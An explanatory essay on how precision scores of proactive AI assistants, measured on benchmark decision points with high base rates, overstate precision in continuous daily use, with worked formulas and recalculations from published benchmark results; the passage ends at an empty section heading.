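# Base-rate inflation in tests of proactive assistants: why precision measured at chosen decision points overstates precision in continuous use

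## Proactive assistants and the two ways of testing them

A proactive assistant is an AI system that decides by itself when to notify its user, ask a question or act. In an example from *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an assistant sees a half-finished shopping list and a text message from a roommate saying they are out of soap, and adds soap to the list. A reactive assistant would add the soap only when told to.

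A proactive assistant decides each time, on the evidence it has, whether to intervene or keep quiet. A timer also goes off unprompted, but *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) does not count this as a proactive decision because the user set the rule in advance. Developers of proactive assistants therefore need to know how often the interruptions are justified. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers, and the result depends a good deal on which moments the set includes.

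### A call during a medical appointment

Suppose a user has a clinic appointment from 14:00 to 14:45 and has switched on Do Not Disturb, which silences calls and notifications. At 14:10 her daughter's school calls. Should the phone ring?

Phones already handle such exceptions with fixed rules. Google's *Limit interruptions with Modes & Do Not Disturb on Android* describes filters that let chosen people or apps through, and an option that lets a call ring if the same person calls twice in 15 minutes. These rules are predictable, but they don't take the situation into account. With the repeat-call option on, a salesman who redials gets through, but a school that calls only once doesn't unless the user has already allowed its number.

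Software can also judge the case from its context, and researchers worked on part of this problem well before today's language models. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a study of 418 phone users and more than 31,000 calls, in which five features of the phone's state, such as the time since the last call and whether the screen was locked, predicted with 79.62% accuracy whether the user was available for a call. In the clinic case, the user is plainly unavailable, so the software must also judge whether the call matters enough to disturb her anyway. Apple's *How to turn Do Not Disturb off or on* describes a feature that comes closer to making this judgment. It uses the content of each notification to let important ones interrupt and to silence the rest, except where the user has already specified what to allow or silence.

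A fully proactive assistant has more to decide than a filter on incoming notifications, because it can also offer help when nothing has arrived on the phone. For example, it might notice at 14:50 that the appointment has overrun and offer to warn the person the user is meeting at 15:00. It also has more than two ways to respond. *Proactive Service Agents* lists staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and in the clinic the assistant could let the call ring, or text the school that the user will call back. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into "when to assist", a yes-or-no decision, and "how to assist", which arises only after a yes. Precision as used here concerns the yes-or-no decision, so most of the other detail can wait when counting errors.

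### Snapshot tests

A snapshot test freezes the device state at one moment, and the tester asks what the assistant should do there. For the clinic case the frozen record might contain the following:

- Time: Tuesday, 14:10
- Location: a clinic
- Calendar: medical appointment until 14:45
- Phone: Do Not Disturb on since 13:58
- Recent activity: a message to the school that morning about the daughter's cough
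- Incoming: a call from the school

The assistant gives one judgement, and the tester compares it with a human verdict on whether an exception was warranted.

Published snapshots contain similar material. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) describes the phone contexts in one benchmark, ProactiveMobile, as a combination of user profile, device state, outside information such as weather and holidays, and recent behaviour. For desktop computers, Tang and colleagues store a screenshot, a timestamp and details of the active application, and supply the previous five minutes of events as history. A snapshot can therefore include earlier events, but the assistant had no influence on them, and the snapshot contains nothing that happens afterwards.

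*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on scenarios made up of timestamped events in a simulated set of personal apps. At each checkpoint, the software resets the environment to its starting state and replays the events up to then, so nothing the assistant did at an earlier checkpoint carries over. The assistant may look things up over several rounds before it returns one response or no action. If it wrongly let a courier's call ring at 14:05, the snapshot for 14:10 doesn't include the mistake, and the user is no more irritated than before.

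*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated interruptions can make a user less willing to accept help later, and that a test that ends after one response cannot measure this effect. Nathani and colleagues go further, arguing that only interaction with a real or simulated user gives a faithful evaluation. That seems too strong if the question is only whether an assistant can tell a school's call from a courier's, which a single-response test can measure well. The objection is stronger when someone uses the score to predict how the assistant will perform over a day of use.

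### Streaming tests

A streaming test plays a continuous record and lets the assistant act or stay silent at any time. In the clinic case, the record might run from 13:30 to 15:30 and include the drive, the waiting room, two newsletters, the courier, the school and long stretches when nothing happens. The assistant has to find the moment at 14:10 on its own. After letting the call through, it should not announce the missed call, the voicemail and the school's follow-up message one after another.

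*InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind built from video. Its opening example is the instruction "Tell me when the water boils". The system should speak once boiling is visible, stay quiet while the pot merely simmers, and not repeat itself afterwards. For models that can only answer one prompt at a time, a small control program prompts the model at every second of video to decide whether to speak, and silence is always a valid answer. In 69 of the 1,060 interactions the awaited event never happens, so the system should stay silent throughout, and a single utterance loses all credit.

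Those systems are given a question or a standing instruction that specifies what to watch for. Nobody has told the assistant in the clinic to watch for the school. *APM-Bench* (2026), which uses video from the wearer's point of view, is closer to that situation. The assistant receives an unlabelled interval and must intervene only if a response would be useful and actionable in that interval. Otherwise, it must return "SILENT".

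In continuous use, a proactive assistant should usually stay silent. Nathani and colleagues include this in their formal description, where the assistant proposes nothing at most time steps. A streaming test can reproduce this proportion of silence if the recording is long enough and keeps the uneventful parts. A short clip cut around an event doesn't reproduce it, even if the clip is continuous.

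### Why developers prefer snapshots

Testing an assistant on snapshots takes less computation than running it continuously. Song and colleagues timed 18 system configurations, and only 5 finished at least 90% of their one-second polls in time. Tool-using agents took about half a minute per poll. If a phone assistant were as slow as these agents and judged its situation once a minute, a 16-hour day would require 960 judgements and about eight hours of computation. Simulation removes some of the waiting, since Nathani and colleagues can run scenarios that span hours of simulated time in minutes, but the model still has to make every judgement.

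Tests at chosen decision points are also repeatable. Pei and colleagues collected 800 responses from each of ten models on the same 400 scenarios, and the same annotator judged every model on a given scenario. In an interactive stream, the first intervention changes what the user does next, so two assistants that start in the same situation soon face different ones.

Labelling is perhaps the strongest practical reason for testing at chosen moments. A person can study a single moment and decide whether help was warranted, and others can check that decision, as thirty experts did for the more than 3,660 instances of *ProactiveMobile*. A continuous record must be labelled throughout, including the parts that nobody thought about. *ProAgent* (2025), which describes an assistant that uses sensor data, reports that users do not mark every moment when they would welcome help. Someone might not mark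 a moment for a reminder to stand up, yet find the reminder acceptable when it appears. Some apparent false alarms in a streaming test are therefore due to missing labels, and the test can understate precision.

Moments that warrant an intervention are also rare. If a user's day contains five, a developer who wants a hundred from continuous recording has to collect 20 days and sort through 19,200 minutes. It is far quicker to use only decision points, the moments a tester picks because an intervention is, or might seem to be, warranted. Tang and colleagues, for example, chose no-action moments that resemble the real triggers and left out periods of inactivity, because they wanted the model to distinguish subtle differences in need. This is a sensible way to test discernment.

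Song and colleagues have some indirect evidence that scores from such convenient tests may not carry over to continuous use. They ran several models both live, where the model decides second by second, and offline, where it receives the whole video at once and states when it would respond. Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher than Gemma-3n offline (27.2 versus 16.1 overall), but Gemma-3n scored higher live (27.8 versus 18.7). A whole video is not a snapshot, so the reversal does not transfer directly to snapshot tests, but it suggests that judging a complete recording and deciding as events unfold are different skills.

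### Counting right and wrong decisions

At any moment an intervention is either warranted or not, and the assistant either intervenes or stays silent. That gives four outcomes:

- **Correct intervention:** the school calls about a sick child, and the assistant lets the phone ring.
- **False alarm:** the courier calls to confirm a delivery, and the assistant lets the phone ring.
- **Miss:** the school calls, and the assistant keeps the phone silent.
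- **Correct silence:** the courier calls, and the assistant keeps the phone silent.

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on proactive assistants built on language models, calls the same four outcomes Correct-Detection, False-Detection, Missed-Need and Non-Response. In all of this work, people judge what counts as warranted. Lu and colleagues took a majority vote of three annotators, whereas Pei and colleagues had one annotator judge each response.

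Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 25 snapshots of calls and messages that arrive during appointments. Ten warrant an exception to Do Not Disturb and fifteen do not. The assistant intervenes twelve times. Nine interventions are correct and three are false alarms, which leaves one miss and twelve correct silences. These counts give five measures.

| Measure | Definition | In the 25 snapshots |
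|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | Share of judged moments at which an intervention is warranted | 10 of 25 = 40% |
| Precision | Share of the assistant's interventions that were warranted | 9 of 12 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of warranted interventions that the assistant made | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of moments needing no action at which the assistant acted anyway | 3 of 15 = 20% |
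| False discovery rate | Share of interventions that were unwarranted | 3 of 12 = 25% |

The base rate is a property of the set of moments, so it would be 40% whatever the assistant did. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the same three false alarms as their numerator. The false positive rate divides them by the fifteen occasions on which the assistant should have kept quiet, and the false discovery rate divides them by the twelve occasions on which it spoke. The false discovery rate always equals 1 minus precision. The "False-Alarm" score of Lu and colleagues is a false discovery rate, because it is the share of proposals that the user did not need, but in statistics "false alarm rate" commonly means the false positive rate. Readers should therefore check the denominator when they meet either phrase.

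Tang and colleagues link low precision to alert fatigue, in which users who have seen too many false alarms ignore the assistant or switch it off. They link low recall to needs that users must then meet by themselves. Neither measure is much use alone, since an assistant can avoid every miss by always acting. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models that Pei and colleagues tested, held back in only 0.38% of its responses. The annotators never faulted it for failing to act, but they accepted only 55.13% of what it did.

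### A day of 960 moments

All the calculations that follow use the example of a phone assistant that decides once a minute whether to intervene. A waking day of 16 hours has 960 such moments. The example assumes that five of them warrant an intervention, such as the school's call in the clinic, a cancelled train, a double booking, a forgotten dose of medicine and a suspicious card payment. The base rate is therefore 5 in 960, or about 0.5%. A real user might have two such moments or twenty. The example also assumes that each need lasts exactly one minute, which real needs seldom do.

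A few of the 955 moments that need no action are near misses, also called hard negatives. They resemble moments that need action, but the assistant should stay silent, as with the courier's call in the clinic. Most of the 955 are quiet moments, when nothing suggests that action is needed, such as when the phone is lying on a table or its owner is reading the news.

Over such a day, plain accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) is nearly worthless as a score, because an assistant that never does anything is right at 955 of 960 moments, or 99.5% of the time. A full day does allow us to measure false alarms per hour, which is the number of unwarranted interventions divided by the hours of observation. Eight false alarms in 16 waking hours come to one every two hours. This rate can't be calculated for the 25 snapshots because they have no duration.

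The 75% precision measured on the 25 snapshots is not a reliable forecast for the 960 minutes of the day. Precision depends on how common warranted moments are as well as on how well the assistant tells them apart. An intervention was warranted in 40% of the snapshots but is warranted in only about 0.5% of the day's minutes, so the same assistant, with the same judgement, can score well on the test while most of its interruptions at home are false alarms. How much worse it will do is harder to say, because the no-action cases also differ. All fifteen in the test were calls or messages that somebody might have thought important, whereas in most of the day's 955 no-action minutes nothing happens and even a clumsy assistant has little reason to speak. A correction that treats both kinds of no-action case alike can make the assistant look far worse than it is.

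## How the base rate enters precision

A hypothetical assistant has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. A developer tests it on 1,000 snapshots, half of which warrant an intervention. The assistant intervenes in 450 of the 500 snapshots that warrant it and in 25 of the other 500. Of its 475 interventions, 450 are correct, so its precision is 0.947.

The same assistant then runs for a day of 960 moments, 5 of which warrant an intervention. It catches 4.5 of them on average, but it also acts at 5% of the other 955 moments, which gives about 48 false alarms, or three an hour. Only 4.5 of its roughly 52 interventions are correct, so its precision is about 0.09.

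The test had one no-action moment for every moment that warranted action, while the day has 191, so A has far more chances during the day to raise a false alarm for each chance to be useful.

### The formula

The same count works for any set of moments. Let b be the base rate, R recall and F the false positive rate. Among N moments, bN warrant an intervention, and the assistant acts at bRN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N moments need no action, and the assistant acts at (1 − b)FN of them. Precision is the first number of interventions divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

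precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

For the 25 clinic snapshots, the formula gives (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75, the same as the direct count.

A developer can forecast precision in use by taking R and F from the test and b from the setting where the assistant will run. This works only if the assistant behaves the same way within each class in both settings, so that it acts on the same share of no-action moments in daily use as it did in the test.

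Streaming tests already report precision similar to the 0.09 in the example. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests memory assistants on continuous first-person video. When models had to decide whether to notify the user, recall reached 79.5%, but precision was almost always below 10%. The low base rate explains only part of this, because the models also sent notifications indiscriminately. Precision alone can't distinguish a low base rate from a high false positive rate.

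### The same result as odds

The formula is easier to use when written as odds. The ratio of correct interventions to false alarms is bR to (1 − b)F, which splits into two factors:

odds of being right = b / (1 − b) × R / F

The factor b / (1 − b) is the base-rate odds and depends only on the set of moments. It is 1 to 1 in the half-and-half test and 5 to 955, or 1 to 191, over the day. The factor R / F, called the likelihood ratio, depends only on the assistant. For A it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A's odds of being right are therefore 18 to 1 in the test, a precision of 18/19, and 18 to 191 over the day, a precision of 18/209.

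The odds form also implies that a developer would have to raise R / F from 18 to 191 for A to be right as often as wrong over the day. Better recall would help little, since even catching every warranted moment would raise A's precision only from 0.086 to 0.095. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 0.16. At its present recall, A would reach a precision of one half if its false positive rate fell to about 0.0047, or one false alarm in every 212 moments that need no action.

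### Medical tests and intrusion alarms

Doctors faced this problem long before anyone built proactive assistants, because they use tests on patients quite unlike those in the published studies. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) illustrates it with liver scans. Of 263 patients with abnormal scans, 231 (0.88) had abnormal pathology, but so did three quarters of all the patients in the study. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients had abnormal pathology, the proportion among those with abnormal scans would be about 0.45. The paper also gives the calculation in odds. In the study, base-rate odds of 3.0 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 2.41 give odds of about 7.2 to 1 that a patient with an abnormal scan has abnormal pathology.

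Medical writers use "sensitivity" for recall, "specificity" for 1 minus the false positive rate, and "positive predictive value" for precision. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for makers of medical tests, gives an example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the same rates as the clinic assistant's. The test's positive predictive value is 82% when half the people tested have the condition and 19% when 5% do. The guide concludes that comparing devices on predictive values is valid only if they were evaluated on similar populations. The same applies to assistants whose precision was measured on different benchmarks.

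Computer security is a closer analogy, since an intrusion detector watches a continuous record in which almost nothing is wrong. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.7 has a much smaller effect, reducing precision from 66% to 58% at the stricter false positive rate. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor for such systems.

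The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when judging probabilities by intuition. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he also considers how people respond to false alarms. There were no experiments with security staff, so he used research on operators of power stations, mills and ships, which he took to suggest that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Phone users may react differently, but more than nine in ten of A's interventions over the day are false alarms.

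*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reports similar numbers for deceptive calls and messages. A defence that wrongly stops 0.1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of only 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. The paper suggests running such checks only at high-value decision points, which raises the base rate the defence faces. An assistant could similarly wake only when a message arrives or a calendar entry changes, but these moments would be harder to judge on average, so its false positive rate might rise as well.

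### Which scores move with the base rate

Assistant B is more cautious than A, and comparing the two shows how the choice of score can mislead. B acts at only 60% of the moments that warrant action and acts wrongly at 0.5% of the others. The table gives both assistants' scores on the half-and-half test and over the day.

| Score | A, half-and-half | A, day | B, half-and-half | B, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
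| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.086 | 0.992 | 0.386 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.993 |

Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the base rate because each is calculated within one class. If a developer adds more no-action moments to a test, the number of false alarms grows in proportion, so the false positive rate stays the same. Balanced accuracy doesn't change either, because it is the average of recall and the share of no-action moments at which the assistant correctly stayed silent.

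The area under the ROC curve is stable across base rates for the same reason. Many assistants score each moment and act when the score passes a threshold. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as that threshold varies, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that precision can vary by more than a factor of ten across base rates while this area stays the same.

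Precision depends on the base rate because its denominator includes cases from both classes. F1 does too, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. As the base rate falls, precision and F1 fall, but accuracy rises for A and B, because both are better at keeping quiet than at detecting needs, and almost every moment of the day calls for keeping quiet. Both still fall short of the 99.5% accuracy that an assistant gets by never acting. This weakness of accuracy is well known, yet *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) cites a review in which 201 of 517 papers on imbalanced problems used accuracy.

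Researchers who avoid accuracy often choose another score that also changes with the base rate. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, tested common scores by changing the size of one class while keeping the proportions of right and wrong answers within it fixed. Accuracy, macro F1, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient all changed, but macro recall, which for two classes is balanced accuracy, did not. Opitz quotes papers that chose macro F1 or the Matthews coefficient because their data were imbalanced. Macro F1 weights the classes equally, but each class's F1 includes its precision, which depends on how many cases of the other class are in the test.

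Developers should not report only the scores that stay stable when the base rate changes. Balanced accuracy is much higher for A than for B, yet A raises 48 false alarms a day and B raises five. The area under the ROC curve can mislead in a similar way, because most of it covers thresholds that nobody would use. Over the day, even an assistant with perfect recall can reach 50% precision only if its false positive rate is below about 0.0052, and more than 99% of the horizontal axis lies beyond that point. Brabec and Machlica make this objection for network security, where they put the useful region at false positive rates of at most one in 10,000.

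Stable scores are useful because they still apply when the base rate differs from the test's. But a user needs precision to know how often an interruption will be worth having, and calculating precision also requires the base rate.

### Rankings can reverse

A has a higher F1 than B on the half-and-half test (0.92 to 0.75) but a lower F1 over the day (0.16 to 0.47). A developer who used the test F1 to choose between them would pick the assistant that scores lower in use.

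The reason is that false alarms have little effect on precision when warranted moments are common. In the half-and-half test, A's extra false alarms lower its precision by about 4 points, while its recall is 30 points higher than B's. With fewer warranted moments, precision falls for both assistants, but much faster for A. Their F1 scores are equal at a base rate of about 7.8%, or 75 warranted moments in a day of 960. A scores higher above that rate and B scores higher below it.

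Changing the base rate can reverse the two assistants' ranking on F1 but not on precision. By the odds formula, the assistant with the higher R / F has the higher precision at every base rate, and B's ratio is 120 while A's is 18. F1 also depends on recall, and the base rate changes how much A's higher recall counts relative to B's higher precision. An assistant with both higher recall and a lower false positive rate has the higher F1 at every base rate. The reversal arises when one assistant intervenes readily and the other cautiously, which is a common choice in designing proactive assistants.

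Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show the same reversal for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve, even though the latter covers every threshold. They warn that an author could exploit the reversal by choosing the class ratio at which a favoured system wins. They recommend plotting F1 against the base rate instead of reporting one value.

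Which assistant a user should want depends on more than F1. Compared with B, A makes 1.5 more correct interventions a day and about 43 more false alarms, or roughly 29 extra false alarms for each extra need it meets. Few people would accept that ratio for alerts about double bookings, but someone who must not miss a dose of medicine might accept it for reminders.

### Why trimmed test sets flatter a system

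Developers of test sets often keep every case of the rare class and discard most of the common one. Brabec and Machlica warned against this in 2018. They accept that such down-sampling can be reasonable in training, but precision computed directly on a trimmed test set is too high, and so is the F1 score calculated from it, because the trimmed set leaves out false positives that the system will produce in use.

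A snapshot test made from decision points trims the day in the same way. Suppose a developer records A for a day, keeps all five warranted moments and draws five of the 955 others at random. In those ten snapshots, A will make on average 4.5 correct interventions and 0.25 false alarms, again giving a precision of 0.947. The sampling was fair within each class and every label is correct, but the 950 discarded moments contained about 47 of the day's false alarms.

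Brabec and Machlica wanted test sets to keep the true proportions as far as possible. Two years later, Brabec and colleagues argued that this is neither necessary nor always wise, provided that nobody calculates precision directly from the test results. Unless it is enormous, a test set with the true proportions has too few warranted cases to estimate recall reliably. They would build the set to measure recall and the false positive rate well, then calculate precision from the formula. The later position seems better for proactive assistants, because a full day gives only five chances to measure recall.

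### A measured case

Researchers have derived the effect more often than they have measured it directly. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) explain in *Prevalence Determines Precision* that people who build a dataset with an automatic detector usually cannot tell which of its detections are false. But they could check every flag from their own detector, which was meant to find official economic announcements, because government agencies and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publish the times of these announcements. The detector scanned price records of S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the American share index, and flagged a window when the price moved sharply within two minutes.

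They ran the one detector on three pools of candidate windows:

| Pool | Windows | Base rate | Flagged | Real announcements among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 1,569 | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 0.183 |

Validating the detector on only the meetings and the first Fridays would have given an average precision of 0.955. On the mid-month days, the measured precision was 0.183, and the formula gave 0.177.

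That close agreement shows only that the false positive rate was roughly right for the mid-month pool. Huang and colleagues took the base rate and recall from that pool but derived the false positive rate, 0.361, from the detector's rule. If all three had come from the pool, the formula would merely have rearranged the counts, so its result would have had to match the observed precision. By arithmetic from their counts, the detector flagged about 35% of the mid-month windows that had no announcement, close to the derived rate.

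Recall was less stable. The same arithmetic gives 0.90 for the Federal Reserve meetings and about 0.66 for the mid-month days. If the researchers had used the recall of 0.90 for the mid-month days, the formula would have given a precision of 0.23 instead of 0.177. That error is noticeable, but much smaller than the error in a forecast of 0.955.

A programming mistake caused the high false positive rate. The detector compared price moves over two minutes with the normal variation over one second, so it flagged more than a third of ordinary windows even though its threshold looked strict. Huang and colleagues also simulated a detector with the time scales corrected. At a base rate of 2%, the faulty detector had a precision of 0.053 and the corrected one 0.882.

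The Federal Reserve pool could not have exposed the mistake, because every window in it contained a real announcement and even a detector that flagged everything would have had perfect precision. The first Fridays included only about 36 windows without an announcement. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation at a high base rate provides almost no evidence about performance at a low one, because it gives so little information about the false positive rate.

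They tested one kind of detector on one financial instrument, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much precision a proactive assistant would lose. But F is equally hard to measure for any detector. Fifteen of the 25 clinic snapshots needed no action, so one false alarm more or less would change the measured false positive rate by almost 7 percentage points. That is more than A's entire false positive rate, which already produces 48 false alarms a day.

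## What base rates published benchmarks use

None of the four benchmarks below reports its base rate b or any assistant's false positive rate F alongside its scores. How the developers picked their test moments gives a first idea of b, and for three of the four, the published scores are enough to calculate it.

### How the developers chose the moments

Lu and colleagues released ProactiveBench, the oldest of the four benchmarks, in October 2024. The models they tested are now outdated, but papers on later benchmarks still use ProactiveBench for comparison. Lu's team ran monitoring software on real computers to log keystrokes, mouse actions, clipboard contents and browsing, merged the raw log into short events, and had a language model describe each event. The test set has 233 events from 12 scenarios.

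Some of the recorded events are trivial. In one seven-second stretch, the user opens the Google homepage, switches to a code editor and does nothing there. The assistant makes a suggestion after each event (personalised search tips, a new terminal window, help with coding), and all three are labelled as rejected. ProactiveBench includes some moments when nobody would want help, although they come from people who were busy at a computer.

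For ProAgentBench (February 2026), Tang and colleagues took a screenshot every second while volunteers worked, and their software started a new event whenever the user switched applications. Removing events shorter than three seconds and some other unusable material left 28,528 events from more than 500 hours. A vision-language model then marked the 7,222 events (25.3%) in which the user was working with an AI tool such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT.

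The timing test counts a moment as warranting help if the user turned to an AI tool. From the rest of the log, the developers selected only no-action moments that resembled the warranted ones, so the 25.3% applies to the log and not to the test.

PARE-Bench (April 2026) uses 143 scenarios written for a simulated phone, not logs of real use. Nathani and colleagues had a code-writing agent draft the scenarios, then checked each one themselves. Each scenario has starting data, a schedule of events and a script of the help the assistant should offer. In one, an email changes the user's rental budget, and the assistant should offer to remove the saved flats that now cost too much. The simulated user and the assistant take turns, up to a limit of ten, so the assistant usually has some turns in which it should wait. The developers can also add irrelevant notifications, such as promotional emails,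 at two, four or six a minute. These test whether the assistant is easily distracted, but they don't reproduce an hour in which nothing arrives.

HALO-Arena (October 2026) is the most tightly constructed benchmark. Pei and colleagues used a language model to write 400 scenarios of four to six events each. The assistant is tested after every event, with the simulation reset and replayed each time, which gives 2,160 checkpoints. The model's instructions required every event in a scenario to develop the same need and ruled out a second need. They also required at least one checkpoint at which help would come too early and a later one at which it would come too late. A separate step added 12 to 20 settled background records to each simulated person's apps and files. These records make the evidence harder to find, but the assistant still never observes an uneventful period.

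| Benchmark | Source | Cases | Share needing action | Uneventful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench | Lu and colleagues | 233 test events | Implied: 35% to 49%, depending on the assistant | Some, within periods of computer use |
| ProAgentBench | Tang and colleagues | Moments selected from 28,528 logged events | Log: 25.3% involve an AI tool. Test, implied: about 50% | In the log, but excluded from the timing test |
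| PARE-Bench | Nathani and colleagues | 143 scenarios of up to 10 turns | Not recoverable from the scores | A few turns of waiting |
| HALO-Arena | Pei and colleagues | 400 scenarios, 2,160 checkpoints | Implied: about 63% | None |

The shares marked as implied are calculated from the published scores, as explained below. The lowest of them, 35%, is about 67 times the base rate of the 960-moment day. Pei and colleagues state that their mix of needs does not estimate how often such needs arise in everyday life.

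### Calculating an unpublished base rate

If a paper gives accuracy A, precision P and recall R, a reader can work out b by counting errors. An assistant makes two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. For every warranted moment in the test there are 1 − R misses. There are also R correct interventions, and since these make up a share P of all interventions, there must be R/P interventions in total and R/P − R false alarms. The errors per warranted moment therefore come to

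(1 − R) + (R/P − R) = 1 − 2R + R/P

Warranted moments are a share b of all moments, so errors are b times this amount as a share of all decisions. That share is also 1 − A, which gives

b = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

Once b is known, the false positive rate follows from the number of false alarms:

F = b(R/P − R) / (1 − b)

The 25 clinic snapshots provide a check on the formulas because their base rate is known. The assistant made 21 right decisions out of 25, so A is 0.84, with P = 0.75 and R = 0.90. It made 0.1 misses and 0.3 false alarms per warranted moment, or 0.4 errors in total. Dividing the overall error share of 0.16 by 0.4 gives b = 0.40, and the second formula gives F = 0.20, both of which match the direct count.

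The method works only if all three scores come from the same cases, pooled into one count rather than averaged over users or topics. The correct answer for each case must be settled before the assistant responds, or b will change from one assistant to the next. The assistant must also make some errors, because a perfect score makes the formula zero divided by zero. If these conditions hold, b should be the same for every assistant tested on the same cases, so a reader can check whether they hold by repeating the calculation for each row of a results table.

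### A test in which half the moments warrant help

Tang and colleagues tested six models on ProAgentBench with a plain prompt, which they call zero-shot. The last three columns of this table are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied b | Implied F | Precision at b = 25.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
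| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 51.6% | 97.0% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

All six rows give 0.50, so the developers almost certainly paired each warranted moment with one no-action moment. Rounding in the published percentages can't explain the agreement. In the GPT-4o-mini row, for example, it would change b by less than 0.002.

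Because b is 50% on this test, an assistant that intervened every time would get a precision of 50%, perfect recall and an F1 of 66.7%. GPT-4o-mini's precision is barely better, at 52.7%, and the six models' F1 scores range only from 66.1% to 69.7%. The scores are this close because the models often offered help when the user needed none. The implied false positive rate is 86% for GPT-4o-mini and about half even for DeepSeek-V3.2, the most accurate of the six.

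The last column shows what would happen if warranted moments were as common as AI-related events are in the log, and R and F stayed the same. Precision, the share of interruptions that a user would find worthwhile, would fall to about 0.27 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.34 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An assistant that intervened every time would score 0.25, so the models would keep roughly the same small lead over it.

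These are illustrations, not forecasts. The log also contains moments that are easier to judge than those chosen for the test, so F would probably be lower there and precision higher than the table suggests.

The 25.3% is based on use of AI tools, which is only a proxy for needing help and can overstate or understate that need. Someone who opens a chatbot to translate a sentence may not want an assistant to offer a translation first, and someone stuck on a spreadsheet may never think of asking a chatbot. The participants were also mainly students, who may use these tools more than most people.

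The 25.3% base rate is a share of events, not of minutes or separate needs. The totals imply that the log has at most about 57 events an hour, of which about 14 are AI-related. At that rate, a 16-hour day would contain around 230 AI-related events. Few people have that many separate needs in a day, and part of the explanation must be that a user who moves between a chatbot and a document creates a new event with each switch. AI use was also strongly clustered in time, with many short gaps and a few long ones, so the base rate averages over bursts in which much of the activity involves AI and long stretches in which none of it does.

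### Rows that don't fit

Some rows of the ProAgentBench results imply a base rate above 0.50. The implied rate is between 0.52 and 0.56 for four of the six models when Tang and colleagues ask them to reason step by step before answering. It is 0.52 to 0.54 for the two open models they fine-tuned on real data, but 0.50 for the same models fine-tuned on synthetic data. These differences are too large to be rounding errors. They could arise if the software dropped replies it couldn't interpret, or if some runs used slightly different cases.

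A difference in b can matter more than its size suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 has almost the same precision with step-by-step reasoning as without it (60.9% and 60.8%), while its recall rises from 81.1% to 86.6%. If half the cases in both runs called for intervention, accuracy with reasoning should be about 65.5%, but the published figure is 61.1%. Taken at face value, the three scores imply that b was 0.56 and F was 0.72. Reasoning would then have made the model intervene needlessly far more often, while a higher base rate kept precision from falling. A mistake in the table is at least as likely. Either way, the similar precision scores are not good evidence that reasoning left the false-alarm rate unchanged.

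The fine-tuned models have the best scores in the study. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 741 real examples, reached 71.2% precision and 87.4% recall. Training lowered its implied false positive rate from 71% to 42%, which is a real improvement in judgement. At a base rate of 25.3%, however, its precision would be about 41%, so more than half of its interventions would still be unwarranted.

### When the correct answer depends on the assistant

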